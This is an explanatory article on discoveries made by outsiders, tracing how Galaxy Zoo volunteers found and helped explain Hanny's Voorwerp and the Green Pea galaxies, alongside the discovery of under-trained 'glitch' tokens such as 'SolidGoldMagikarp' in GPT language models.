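# Unexpected discoveries by volunteers and outsiders, from Hanny's Voorwerp to glitch tokens

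## What counts as an unexpected find by an outsider?

People who did not help build a scientific dataset or piece of software sometimes notice something in it that its makers missed. Two well-known examples are one from astronomy and one from research on AI language models.

On 13 August 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, posted a picture of a blue smudge near a galaxy on the forum of Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted images of galaxies for astronomers. She asked, "What's the blue stuff below? anyone?" (quoted in Keel, 2020, *Contributions to a Galaxy Zoo "oral history"*). The smudge turned out to be a huge cloud of glowing gas, which astronomers now call Hanny's Voorwerp, after a Dutch word for "object".

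In February 2023 two researchers outside OpenAI published a list of short strings that the company's GPT language models could not repeat. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report that ChatGPT replied "distribute" when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". A related model responded to other strings on the list with evasions or insults.

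### Finds, anomalies and searches

Both cases are serendipitous finds, which are discoveries that someone makes while looking for something else, or for nothing in particular, and then recognises as worth pursuing. Van Arkel was sorting galaxies during her summer break. Rumbelow and Watkins were studying how GPT models group related words when the same few strange strings kept turning up where they did not seem to belong.

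Such a find starts from an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what the observer or the field expects. Van Arkel had been on the site for a week, and she told the BBC, in *Galaxy Zoo: Citizen science trailblazer marks tenth birthday*, that the blob looked like nothing in the tutorial and might have been a smudge on the camera. That made it an anomaly for a newcomer. It became one for astronomers when they compared the survey's separate colour images and found the blob very bright in one and almost absent from the others. A spectrum added to the puzzle, because the core of the neighbouring galaxy looked far too weak to light up the gas. Many oddities that puzzle newcomers do not puzzle astronomers. When readers of the project's blog offered other blue blobs in January 2008, the astronomer Chris Lintott replied that those were bright in all of the survey's colour filters, as ordinary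 starlight is, whereas van Arkel's was bright in only one.

Her question was also an off-task observation, which is something a participant notices and reports although the assigned task did not ask about it. The term fits Galaxy Zoo, which gave its volunteers a task, better than it fits the GPT strings, because Rumbelow and Watkins set their own task.

A designed search, unlike an accidental find, is a human or automated procedure set up in advance to look for a specified thing, or for outliers by a specified measure. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) built one for strings like "SolidGoldMagikarp". Their program ranks a model's whole vocabulary by a numerical sign that an item rarely appeared in training, then tests the 2% with the strongest sign by prompting the model. An accidental find can also lead to a designed search. After Rumbelow and Watkins came across their first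 few strings, they tested all 50,257 items in the GPT-3 vocabulary with the same request to repeat the item.

An outsider, finally, is someone who is not on the team that built the dataset, survey or model. The word implies nothing about skill.

### Four steps from a sight to a discovery

Noticing, reporting, recognising and explaining a find are separate steps. Different people may take each one, and a find can stall at any of them. Noticing is private, while reporting puts the observation where others can see it. Recognising means that somebody, not necessarily the reporter, judges it worth following up. Explaining means working out what the thing is and why it looked odd.

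Seeing Hanny's Voorwerp, asking about it, recognising its importance and explaining it were separate steps. Hanny van Arkel was the first volunteer to ask about the blue cloud, though others had seen it before her, according to *Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classification and Citizen Science* (2011). Keel, an astronomer who joined the project in its first weeks, writes that about 12 volunteers had seen the image, and that only one other person posted a similar question before the object became well known. Nobody knows what the rest made of it. Van Arkel's question drew little notice at first, as Science News reported in *Galaxy Zoo's blue mystery (part I)*, and Keel does not recall much interest among the science team until near the end of 2007. By January 2008 the team had recognised the object as important but still could not explain it. Their Galaxy Zoo blog post *What's the blue stuff below?*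 (2008) says "at first, we had no clue" and suggests intense star formation, an idea they gave up after analysing the spectrum.

The GPT strings went through the same steps, but two people noticed them, judged them important and reported them within about two months. Strangers then supplied much of the explanation in the comments.

Noticing leaves no trace unless a report follows. Any count of the finds that got away therefore starts, at best, from the second step.

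### How Galaxy Zoo worked in 2007

The images came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which had photographed about a quarter of the sky through five colour filters. Astronomers wanted its galaxies sorted by shape, chiefly into spirals and ellipticals, because shape reflects how a galaxy's stars move. There were too many for any team to sort by eye. Software of the time relied on proxies such as colour, which skewed the results, since selecting ellipticals by their red colour misses the blue ones. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) therefore put 893,212 objects online in *Galaxy Zoo* and asked the public to classify them by eye.

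A newcomer read a short tutorial and then had to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly. After that the site displayed one colour picture after another, each centred on a galaxy that it drew at random and scaled to that galaxy's size. The volunteer pressed one of six buttons:

- elliptical galaxy
- clockwise spiral
- anticlockwise spiral
- other spiral, such as one seen edge-on
- star or "don't know", which also covered artefacts
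- merger

After a volunteer chose a class, the next picture appeared automatically. There was no button for reporting something strange beside a galaxy, and the database stored only the time, the user, the galaxy and the chosen class. A volunteer who wanted to say more had to leave the task.

Galaxy Zoo made up for its volunteers' inexperience by collecting many classifications of each galaxy. *The Galaxy Zoo and Hanny's Voorwerp*, by the Isaac Newton Group of Telescopes, reports that the site received more than 70,000 classifications an hour soon after its launch. Some 100,000 people eventually made more than 40 million classifications, an average of about 38 for each galaxy. Lintott and colleagues counted a galaxy's type as "clean" if at least 80% of the votes agreed, and they gave more weight to volunteers who usually sided with the majority. They warned that this favours majority opinion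 and that people can agree on a wrong answer.

Voting worked well for cataloguing shapes, and the results matched those of professionals. It does not work for an oddity that only one viewer in a dozen remarks on, because it treats a lone dissenting view as noise. The site happened to offer two other ways to pursue such observations. Darch (2017), who studied the project team in *When Scientists Become Social Scientists*, notes that each image on the classification page linked to its SDSS data, so a curious volunteer could look up an object's brightness in each filter and sometimes its spectrum. The team also opened a forum about two weeks after the launch. It had not expected volunteers to contribute anything beyond classifications. By March 2008, with the blue cloud already under study, Lintott and colleagues were calling visual inspection "an excellent method for serendipitous discovery".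 That description was reasonable, though they made it in hindsight.

### What a language model does with text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and computing again. The fragments are called tokens, and they come from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, splits the sentence "It has an appetite." into five tokens: "It", " has", " an", " appetite" and ".". The model receives them as the numbers 1026, 468, 281, 20788 and 13, according to the lists in Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). A leading space is part of the token, so " It" is a separate token, number 632, and the model has to learn from examples that "It" and " It" are the same word.

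A separate program, the tokenizer, sets the vocabulary before the model's training begins. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters). It repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the list is as long as its designers want. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma models have 256,000. Any string that is frequent enough in the sample becomes a token, including a username or a scrap of computer code.

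If developers then train the model itself on a different and much larger body of text, a string that is common in the tokenizer's sample may be almost missing from the training text. The model learns little or nothing about that string's token, which Land and Bartolo call under-trained. They use "glitch token" for much the same thing. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), a short entry on the forum that hosted the 2023 post, instead defines glitch tokens as tokens that cause anomalous output. It is better to use "under-trained" for the cause and "glitch" for the behaviour, because in Land and Bartolo's own tests, typically only 5 to 50% of the tokens that their measure ranked as most suspect in a model failed the prompting test.

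The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the small version of GPT-2). Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with related meanings end up with similar lists. Tokens that never occur in the training text aren't arranged by meaning in this way, and their embeddings tend to cluster together.

The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Programmers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability. A token with a probability of one half has a log-probability of about −0.7, and a token with one chance in a hundred has about −4.6. Adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole passage, which is easier than multiplying many small fractions. With the "temperature" setting at 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same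 answer every time. Some of the strange strings gave different answers even at this setting, which was itself an anomaly.

A base model has only learned to continue text. An assistant such as ChatGPT is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. GPT-2 and GPT-J, an openly available model with the same basic vocabulary, are base models. They almost never repeated one of the strange strings when asked, but this was weak evidence about the strings because the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions. So Rumbelow and Watkins wrote three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, then a fourth without a copy, and let the model continue the pattern.

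What an outsider can see depends on what the developer releases. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters and read the embeddings directly, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-2 and GPT-J. They had access to GPT-3 through a programming interface, where they could fix the temperature and send thousands of prompts, but OpenAI had not published the embeddings, so they could not check one of their hypotheses on that model. ChatGPT offered only a chat window. They complained that it had no settings to control and was changing daily, and by 14 February 2023 the strange behaviour appeared to have stopped.

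### Who the outsiders are

In astronomy, the usual term is citizen science. Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher (2015), in *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy*, apply it to people who make an intellectual contribution to research without being paid to do it. Their examples include not only website volunteers but also people like the Australian amateur Anthony Wesley, who used his own equipment to discover the scar of an impact on Jupiter in July 2009, prompting an international campaign of professional observations. Wesley was examining his own images, whereas Galaxy Zoo's volunteers and the users of language models examine material that other people made and are supposed to understand.

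Whether someone was a paid astronomer is a poor test of whether they were an outsider to Galaxy Zoo. Van Arkel was an outsider by any definition; *Galaxy Zoo: 'Hanny's Voorwerp', a quasar light echo?* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2009), the discovery paper, gives her affiliation as "Netherlands School System". Richard Proctor, another volunteer, ran an IT consultancy and built the software for a later search almost overnight. Keel had been a professional astronomer for some 25 years when he signed up for the forum on 1 August 2007 and asked volunteers to look out for overlapping galaxies. The organisers did not know who he was, so he became the first user they banned. They let him back in after a web search, and within months his name was on the science team's list.

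The people who study language models as outsiders have more training on average. Rumbelow and Watkins worked at SERI-MATS, a programme that prepares people for research on AI safety. The readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* included one who trained small models for research, a web developer with a degree in neuroscience, and the creator of a bot whose name, TPPStreamerBot, had become one of the broken tokens. Land and Bartolo worked at Cohere, which develops its own language models. They were outsiders to the Llama and Gemma models they examined, but insiders to Cohere's Command R, where they found 306 under-trained tokens.

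## How was Hanny's Voorwerp found and explained?

Van Arkel posted her question about five weeks after Galaxy Zoo opened, but very little came of it for the next four months. By Keel's account, that changed near the end of 2007, when people began looking for the blue smudge in other sky surveys.

Keel then photographed the smudge himself on the night of 30/31 December, through blue, green and red filters, with a remotely operated 1-metre telescope at Kitt Peak, Arizona. It showed up again, which ruled out van Arkel's worry that it was a mark on the camera. Its light also seemed to be concentrated in a narrow range of wavelengths that both Keel's green filter and the survey's let through. Stars shine across the whole spectrum, whereas thin, hot gas shines mostly at a few fixed wavelengths, called emission lines. Lintott says in the University of Alabama press release *Schoolteacher Discovers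 'Cosmic Ghost'* that the astronomers first took the object for a distant galaxy, but gave up that idea when they realised it had no stars in it.

A single bright line isn't enough to work out how far away the gas is. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to us, an effect called redshift, so different atoms at different distances can produce the same observed wavelength. Keel recalls that the smudge could still have been a nebula in the foreground, or an enormous cloud of hydrogen at a redshift of 3.3, most of the way across the visible universe. Hydrogen emits strongly in the ultraviolet at 1,216 ångströms, which a redshift of 3.3 would stretch to about 5,230 ångströms, in the green. Oxygen gas belonging to IC 2497, the spiral galaxy next to the smudge, would produce a green line at nearly the same wavelength. To choose between these explanations, the team needed a spectrum,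 which spreads the light out by wavelength and shows all the lines at once.

### Getting a spectrum

Keel and his colleagues searched observatories' online schedules for anyone they had studied or worked with who had time on a suitable telescope. Keel contacted Gabriela Canalizo, whom he knew from an informal lunch group of Christians at conferences. She passed the request to her postdoc Vardha Bennert, who was about to observe at Lick Observatory in California. Meanwhile, the Oxford members of the team contacted Matt Jarvis's group, which was about to use the 4.2-metre William Herschel Telescope on La Palma. Jarvis's group had been studying very distant hydrogen clouds and guessed that the smudge might be one. The guess was wrong, but it helped to get the smudge observed.

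Late on 8 January 2008, the observers on La Palma took a 30-minute exposure with the spectrograph slit across both the nucleus of IC 2497 and the cloud. They emailed Keel a screenshot with a message he paraphrases as "OK, smart guy, figure those out".

*Galaxy Zoo: 'Hanny's Voorwerp', a quasar light echo?*, the 2009 discovery paper, reports that the velocities of the cloud and the galaxy IC 2497 differ by only 269 kilometres per second. This redshift measurement placed the cloud beside the galaxy, some 700 million light-years away, and immediately ruled out both a foreground nebula and a far more distant hydrogen cloud.

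Young stars were a more serious candidate, because their ultraviolet light often makes nearby gas glow by ionizing it, or knocking electrons off its atoms. Ionizing hydrogen takes a photon of at least 13.6 electronvolts. But the cloud's spectrum had a line that helium emits after losing both its electrons (He II), which requires photons of at least 54 electronvolts, and lines from neon that had lost four ([Ne V]), which requires about 100. Starlight contains too few photons of such high energy to account for these lines.

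Collisions can also put gas in this state without any light, so the team considered shock waves, perhaps driven by a jet from the galaxy. Shocks need speeds of about 400 kilometres per second to produce the helium and neon lines, but velocities across the cloud varied by only 90 kilometres per second. Shocked gas should also have been at around 20,000 degrees, whereas the oxygen lines indicated about 13,500.

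The remaining candidate was a black hole. Gas falling towards the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy heats up and can outshine all the galaxy's stars, emitting plenty of hard ultraviolet and X-ray light. Astronomers call this an active nucleus, or a quasar when it is very luminous. The relative strengths of the cloud's spectral lines matched those of gas near an active nucleus. But the slit had also crossed the nucleus of IC 2497, and the activity there was far too weak to light up such a large cloud. Lintott's reaction, in one of the team's emails, was "That makes no sense. Excellent." Keel writes that working this out was one of very few moments in his career when the hair stood up on the back of his neck.

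### The missing power

Bennert's spectra from Lick, taken about a month later, showed the same lines. The spectra were fainter but separated nearby wavelengths better, so the team could set an upper limit on the density of the gas. With that limit, it could calculate in two ways how bright the nucleus had to be.

The cloud's glow sets a minimum for the nucleus's output of ionizing light. Ionized hydrogen keeps recapturing electrons, and about one recapture in twelve gives off a photon in a particular blue-green line, so the brightness of that line gives the total number of recaptures. For the cloud to keep glowing, an atom must be re-ionized for each recapture. As seen from the nucleus, the cloud covers only about 3% of the sky, so the nucleus must emit far more ionizing light than the cloud catches. The result is at least 10⁴⁵ ergs per second, roughly 260 billion times the total output of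 the Sun.

The maximum comes from the state of the gas. The ratio of two oxygen lines indicated about six ionizing photons for every thousand gas particles. The gas had fewer than 50 particles per cubic centimetre, so it had at most about 0.3 ionizing photons per cubic centimetre. Given the gas's distance from the nucleus, this implies an output of at most 3.2 × 10⁴⁵ ergs per second. The two estimates use different spectral lines and agree to within a factor of about three, which is good for a calculation of this kind.

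A nucleus of that power should be about as bright in X-rays. The Swift satellite observed the galaxy for about 3,700 seconds in February 2008 and recorded fewer than three photons from it. Unless something was blocking the X-rays, the nucleus was more than 1,000 times too faint to light the cloud. The team noted in the discovery paper that a column of gas of about 10²⁴ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre along our line of sight would absorb most of the X-rays that Swift could detect.

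The team used infrared light to check for a hidden quasar, because dust that hides a quasar absorbs its energy and re-emits it as heat. They put the galaxy's far-infrared output at 1.5 × 10⁴⁴ ergs per second, about a tenth of what a hidden quasar would require. But elsewhere the same paper gives a figure of 6 × 10⁴⁴ from the same satellite, which weakens the argument by reducing the shortfall to between twofold and fivefold. The dust's temperature is better evidence against a hidden quasar, since the dust is colder than that around most powerful nuclei.

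The paper spent a long time in review. By Keel's account, the referee wanted the raw data and a full narrative of how the team had processed them, then complained that the narrative was too long. Keel reprocessed everything and found that ripples in the spectrographs' optics had distorted the ratio of the oxygen line to a hydrogen line. Correcting this changed the number but not the conclusion. The referee also objected that the team couldn't demonstrate a mismatch of 1,000, or even one much greater than 100. Keel commented, "Fine. Point made." The mismatch was enormous either way, but the objection turned out to be a good one.

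### Hidden or faded

The mismatch has two natural explanations. The quasar might still be shining, with dust blocking its light toward us but not toward the cloud, or it might have faded.

Gas within about 1,600 light-years of the nucleus receives less than half as much ionizing light as the cloud does, though it is some 40 times closer. A hidden quasar's light would therefore have to escape through one channel, about 20 degrees in half-angle, that happened to point at the cloud. Even heavily buried nuclei normally leak some X-rays, which scatter off surrounding gas. Assuming a typical leak of 1%, the team calculated that Swift should have detected about 130 photons.

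The fading explanation depends on how long light takes to travel. Light that goes from the nucleus to the cloud and makes the gas there glow takes a longer route to Earth than light that comes straight from the nucleus. The cloud is 45,000 to 70,000 light-years from the nucleus, depending on the angle, so the glow we see was caused by light that left the nucleus tens of thousands of years before the light we see directly from it. If the quasar went out in between, we would see a bright cloud beside a dim galaxy. The team estimated that the outburst, or the end of a longer bright phase, happened about 100,000 years earlier.

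Astronomers had seen light echoes before, starting with one around a star that flared up in 1901, but never from a whole galactic nucleus. The term fits the Voorwerp only loosely, because dust reflects the light in a true light echo, while most of the Voorwerp's glow comes from gas that absorbs the light and re-emits it. This gas goes on glowing for some 8,000 years after its supply of light stops, which blurs the record of the quasar's past brightness. The team argued for an echo, but they put a question mark in the paper's title and left open the possibility that the quasar had not dimmed but had become surrounded by dust during the last 100,000 years.

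### What later telescopes added

Radio astronomers published first, partly because of the delays in review. Michael Garrett, then director of the Dutch radio astronomy institute ASTRON, had heard about the object on a podcast while driving to a meeting, and later gave it some of the telescope time he controlled as director. *Revealing Hanny's Voorwerp* (2009), by Józsa, Garrett and colleagues, reported that the cloud is the lit part of a much larger complex of cold hydrogen, probably left over from an encounter between IC 2497 and other galaxies. It also reported faint radio emission stretching from the galaxy towards the cloud, and favoured the hidden quasar explanation, with an outflow that had cleared a path through the dust in that direction. *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2010), by Rampadarath and colleagues, used sharper radio images to confirm that the galaxy has an active nucleus, and found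 a burst of star formation around it. It too interpreted the results as support for a hidden quasar.

X-ray observations appeared to show that the quasar had faded, rather than being hidden behind gas. In *The Sudden Death of the Nearest Quasar*, Schawinski, Evans and colleagues (2010) used the Suzaku satellite, which can detect X-rays energetic enough to pass through thick gas, and found no sign of a buried quasar powerful enough to light the Voorwerp. The XMM-Newton satellite detected a faint source of less energetic X-rays with no absorbing gas in front of it. Taking this to be the nucleus, they concluded that the quasar had dimmed by a factor of at least 100, and more likely over 10,000, within 70,000 years.

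*The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel and colleagues, 2012) describes Hubble Space Telescope images showing that parts of the cloud do contain newly formed stars. These stars light their immediate surroundings, but an active nucleus ionized the cloud as a whole. The images also show a ring of gas expanding from near the nucleus, on the side away from the cloud.

The nucleus was hidden and had also faded. Sartori, Schawinski and colleagues (2017), in *Joint NuSTAR and Chandra analysis of the obscured quasar in IC 2497*, observed the galaxy with the NuSTAR telescope in September 2016. NuSTAR is more sensitive to energetic X-rays than Suzaku was, and it recorded far more of them than the faint, unabsorbed source could explain. The best fit was a nucleus behind about 2 × 10²⁴ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre, twice the column that the discovery paper had named as its loophole.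 XMM-Newton had probably seen scattered light mixed with X-rays from star formation. After correcting for the absorption, Sartori and colleagues estimated the present output at 2 to 5 × 10⁴⁴ ergs per second, against about 10⁴⁶ in the past, a drop of about 50 times in roughly 100,000 years.

The referee was right to doubt a factor of 1,000, and the figure of 10,000 was far off. The evidence for fading still holds, because the new estimate already allows for the hidden emission. That estimate is imprecise because NuSTAR collected only about 145 photons from the source in its upper energy band, over a background nearly as large.

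Fabbiano and Elvis (2019), in *The Soft X-ray Counterpart of Hanny's Voorwerp near IC 2497*, re-examined images from the Chandra X-ray telescope and found a faint streak of 44 photons running from the galaxy towards the cloud. They compare it with the cones of gas that hidden nuclei light up in many nearby galaxies. The comparison makes the Voorwerp look less exotic, but it doesn't reduce the gap in power, which they also put at a factor of about 50.

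The most recent study devoted to the object is *Relic jet activity in "Hanny's Voorwerp"* (Smith, Krause and colleagues, 2022). Its first author, Daniel Smith, had been one of the observers on La Palma in January 2008. The LOFAR radio telescope, which works at low frequencies, clearly showed the emission that Józsa's team had glimpsed. The emission is bright at low frequencies and almost absent at higher ones. Emission from fast electrons fades first at high frequencies, so this pattern indicates old material, which the study calculated to be more than 100 million years old. The jet that produced it had therefore stopped long before the quasar lit the cloud.

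Smith and colleagues reconstruct the history in three stages. A close encounter with another galaxy scattered hydrogen around IC 2497, then a jet pushed through it about 100 million years ago and shut off. Around 100,000 years ago, the quasar flared and lit the gas that the jet had swept up. The jet's role in shaping the cloud is the least certain part. The gap in the hydrogen where the jet lies might be a trick of perspective, or the hydrogen may only seem to be missing there because the quasar ionized it.

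Later papers treat the fading as established. The review *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025) and the survey plan *K-DRIFT Science Theme* (2026) both describe the object as an echo of past activity. *AGN Archaeology* (Casey, Hickox and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the best-known fading nucleus and adds 34 others from a search of survey spectra. *Archaeology of Galactic Nuclei Activity* (Moiseev, Arshinova and Smirnova, 2026) treats it as the prototype of its class and reports that the nucleus faded by a factor of almost 100. Based on the 2009 infrared argument, it also says that the nucleus shows no activity and is not simply obscured. The claim of no activity is hard to reconcile with the NuSTAR result. It has become easier to accept that a quasar could fade so fast. Keel remembers theorists being uneasy in 2009 about large changes within 10,000 years, but astronomers have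 since watched other active nuclei change markedly within a few years.

### Where luck came in

Luck mattered most in getting the spectrum. Nobody had planned for Canalizo's lunch group to lead to Lick, or for the observers on La Palma to be interested in distant hydrogen clouds. Keel notes that Bennert's dissertation would have made her a good recruit if anyone had been looking for one. Keel had written his doctoral thesis on weakly active galactic nuclei, a class that includes the nucleus of IC 2497. To interpret the cloud's ultraviolet light, he went back to his notes from a graduate course on interstellar gas, which he had never expected to need for a galaxy.

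Without the contact on La Palma, the answer would probably have come only about a month later, because the team had asked for spectra through two separate routes and the Lick data led to the same conclusion. The delay from August to December was far longer. After January 2008, most of the progress came from ordinary applications for telescope time, including the one for the NuSTAR observation that corrected the size of the drop. The team had called for that test in the discovery paper, where they wrote that only more energetic X-rays could rule out a partly hidden nucleus.

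## How did volunteers turn odd objects into known classes?

On 12 August 2007, the day before she asked about the blue smudge, van Arkel started another thread on the Galaxy Zoo forum, titled "Give peas a chance!", about a small, round, green object. The thread was a joke, but it led to a new class of galaxy, which astronomers now call Green Peas. Volunteers worked on these objects for most of a year before an astronomer took up the subject.

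In the first 11 months, 105 people wrote 1,193 posts in van Arkel's thread. Most of the early ones were puns about soup. Galaxy Zoo's *Peas in the Universe, Goodwill and a History of Zooite Collaboration*, written by a forum moderator, shows that van Arkel wasn't the first to post a Pea. A volunteer called Pat had posted one the day before and asked whether it was a quasar, and another volunteer had posted a smooth yellowish-green galaxy on the forum's second day. Neither post started a collection. Van Arkel's thread gave people a place to collect these objects, and they kept adding to it because it was funny.

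Most green objects in the survey's pictures are not Peas. The camera photographed the sky through one filter after another, so an asteroid or satellite that moved in the meantime could show up in a single colour. Camera faults and light spilling from bright stars also left green marks. The moderator's history reproduces a collage of ten green things from the forum, only one of which was actually green. By mid-December the thread held about 300 images, chosen only because they looked like peas.

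### Why the Peas are green

The explanation came from another thread, in which a volunteer had asked about a "green coloured thingy". The survey's public archive included the object's spectrum, and two volunteers made progress interpreting it before any astronomer replied. Fluffyporcupine thought the spectrum suggested star formation and noted its large amount of doubly ionized oxygen. Arralen argued that the lines were too narrow for a quasar, and that the object was oddly bright for something so small and far away. On 14 December Kevin Schawinski, one of the project's founders, became the first member of the science team to comment on a Pea. The next day he concluded that Peas were galaxies with extremely strong emission lines.

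Doubly ionized oxygen, written [O III], has lost two electrons and emits most strongly at 5,007 ångströms. If a galaxy has redshift z, we observe this line at 5,007 × (1 + z) ångströms. The survey's colour pictures show the g, r and i filters as blue, green and red, so a galaxy with very strong [O III] light looks green only when the line falls in the r filter. This happens at redshifts between about 0.112 and 0.360, which puts the line at 5,570 to 6,810 ångströms.

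In objects closer to us, the line falls in the g filter and looks blue. Hanny's Voorwerp, at a redshift of 0.05, looks blue because of the same line that makes the Peas green. At a redshift of about 0.1 the line falls in a gap between the two filters. Beyond 0.36 it moves towards the i filter, which the pictures show as red. The green also depends on how the pictures assign colours, because light at 6,500 ångströms looks red to the human eye.

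Many galaxies emit some [O III] light without looking green, so the line also has to be exceptionally strong. In the most extreme Peas, the line carries as much energy as about 1,000 ångströms of the surrounding spectrum, which is most of the filter's width.

Rick Nowell, an English teacher, then went back through the thread and checked the spectra of the objects people had posted. His first list had 39 objects with the strong oxygen line, and it soon grew to 53. On 24 December he posted a spectrum beside an image, which nobody had done in that thread before. The more active members copied him, so anyone could check a candidate without looking it up. But the 13 most frequent posters supplied 95% of the spectra and wrote 79% of the posts.

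### The written criteria

On 3 January 2008 a volunteer called starry nite asked what exactly people should be looking for. Nowell's answer was a green appearance and a lot of doubly ionized oxygen. Arralen soon showed that these two could come apart, by posting a large oval galaxy with the right spectrum and the wrong appearance. A month later, on 2 February, starry nite identified a Pea without asking anyone to confirm it. The next day he posted six criteria, five about the spectrum and one about distance:

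1. The spectrum is mostly flat apart from its peaks. In most galaxies the combined light of ordinary stars gives the spectrum a definite slope and shape, so this removed normal galaxies.
2. There is an extreme peak at [O III], the line responsible for the colour.
3. Any peak from singly ionized oxygen is lower than the [O III] peak. Gas in which most of the oxygen has lost two electrons is receiving intense, energetic radiation.
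4. Every other peak is also lower than [O III].
5. The hydrogen peaks are narrow. Gas close to a large black hole moves at thousands of kilometres per second, which smears its lines out, so a wide base suggests a quasar.
6. The redshift is between about 0.14 and 0.35, for an object that looks green in the survey's pictures.

The sixth criterion places the line between 5,710 and 6,760 ångströms, well inside the r filter. Starry nite worked out this range from examples, and it is only slightly narrower than the one the astronomers later used.

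The list worked well for ruling out stars, ordinary galaxies and most quasars, but it had two gaps. It had no test for size, so an object like Arralen's oval could pass on its spectrum, and the group never fully settled what to do with such cases. It also couldn't exclude every galaxy with an active nucleus. In some of these, dust hides the fast gas near the black hole, and the only visible lines are narrow ones from gas farther out. Distinguishing these galaxies from star-forming ones requires comparing the strengths of several lines, which nobody in the thread was doing.

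### FermatsBrother's query

Looking for Peas by eye was slow. In January, Starry nite asked whether a program could search the survey for them, and suggested calling it "Pea-Picker". Another volunteer, FermatsBrother, first made a table showing where the [O III] line would fall at each redshift and what colour the object would appear on the screen, which implied that the same kind of galaxy should change colour with distance. On 13 March he amazed the other volunteers by posting six perfect Peas at once, and then explained how he had found them.

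The survey's database accepts requests in SQL, a standard language for searching tables. FermatsBrother's request returned each object's brightness in the g, r and i filters and its identification number, subject to these conditions:

- The object's entry in the table of images matches an entry in the table of spectra. This left out everything without a spectrum, and so without a reliable distance.
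- The survey's confidence in the redshift is above 0.9. He said that he had picked this figure quite arbitrarily.
- The redshift is between 0.27 and 0.30, which puts [O III] at 6,360 to 6,510 ångströms, near the middle of the r filter. A narrow range also kept the search short.
- g − r > 0.4.
- i − r > 0.4.

The last two conditions were the most important because they required the object to be at least 45% brighter through the r filter than through the filters on either side of it. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number means a brighter object, and a difference of 0.4 is a factor of about 1.45. Starlight changes gradually from one filter to the next and rarely produces a bump like this, but a strong line in the middle filter does. A final instruction sorted the results by redshift.

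The query didn't test for size or the oxygen line itself, so someone still had to look at each result. FermatsBrother was astonished that most of his objects appeared to be the same size. They probably appeared that way because the Peas were too small for the survey to measure. The atmosphere and telescope blur everything in its pictures to at least about one arcsecond, so objects smaller than that all appear about as large as the blur.

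Starry nite changed the redshift limits and found several dark red objects, as expected from the table. Another volunteer, laihro, published a much broader query on 9 April, with a long list of results. Starry nite's own list eventually had 248 candidates, each with its redshift and colour.

By then the group was running out of things it could do. Nowell had searched the professional literature and found several individual Peas in published papers, but no paper that treated them as a class. In a summary for newcomers on 2 April, he wrote that nobody had yet explained the galaxies and that talk of doing research together seemed to have dwindled. The volunteers suspected that the objects were unstudied but did not claim a discovery. In May a server failure closed the forum for several weeks.

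### The Peas Project

Carolin Cardamone, a Yale doctoral student working with Schawinski, opened a thread called "Peas Project" on 8 July 2008. She asked for objects that were green, compact and bright in [O III], with redshifts between 0.15 and 0.45. Newcomers found the instructions hard to follow and didn't know which of the two threads to post in, so a clean sample took a while to get.

Richard Proctor, the IT consultant (username waveney), got round this within days. He loaded all the objects people had collected, about 2,000, into a program that displayed each one and offered three answers: green, greenish or not green. The software checked redshift and spectrum automatically, so people only had to judge colour. Several volunteers tried to do the whole set in one evening. The group reached a definite result in a couple of days, with little disagreement. In October the team organised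 a second sorting of 439 objects.

Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, used about 100 of the volunteers' Peas to design a search of their own. They plotted the colours of these galaxies against those of 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars at the same redshifts, then drew boundaries that kept the Peas in and the other two groups out. There were five boundaries, and two of them test for the same bump that FermatsBrother had used:

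- r − i ≤ −0.2
- g − r ≥ (r − i) + 0.5

His limits were stricter, so anything that passed his test would also pass both of these. The other three conditions use the survey's ultraviolet and near-infrared filters, which he had left out. The main advance was that Cardamone and colleagues had fitted their limits against thousands of objects that were not Peas, while the volunteers had set theirs by looking at Peas.

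They applied the five conditions to every object with a spectrum in the right range of redshifts and got 251 Peas. Without the limit on redshift, another 198 objects met the colour conditions. Almost all of these were distant quasars, in which a different line fell in the r filter. Selecting by colour alone would have been wrong for 44% of the objects, and starry nite's sixth criterion was much more than a description of colour.

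The survey's software had classified 215 of the 251 as stars because they were too small to show any shape. The survey had still taken their spectra. It had chosen only seven as galaxies, and most of the others were on its lists of objects with odd colours, to be observed when the equipment had spare capacity. The Peas probably never came up for volunteers to classify. According to *Galaxy Zoo*, the website used extended objects brighter than magnitude 17.77, and the Peas are fainter, at magnitudes 18 to 20.5. Volunteers who came across one while sorting had presumably noticed it in the background of a picture centred on something else.

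### What the Peas turned out to be

Of the 251 Peas, 112 had spectra clear enough to classify. Cardamone and colleagues measured two ratios of line strength, [O III] to one hydrogen line and a nitrogen line to another hydrogen line. Hard radiation from an active nucleus raises both. By this test, 80 of the Peas were forming stars, 13 were mixtures, and 10 had active nuclei with narrow lines, the kind that starry nite's list could not exclude. Nine more had active nuclei with broader hydrogen lines, and eight of these belonged to a known type that nobody had noticed in these galaxies before.

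The 80 star-forming Peas are small. Their typical mass in stars is about 3 billion Suns, and the survey's images put an upper limit of roughly 16,000 light-years on their radius. Most form 3 to 30 solar masses of new stars a year, while the much larger Milky Way forms one or two. At these rates, a Pea would double its mass in stars in 100 million to 1 billion years, around ten times faster than is normal for galaxies at this distance.

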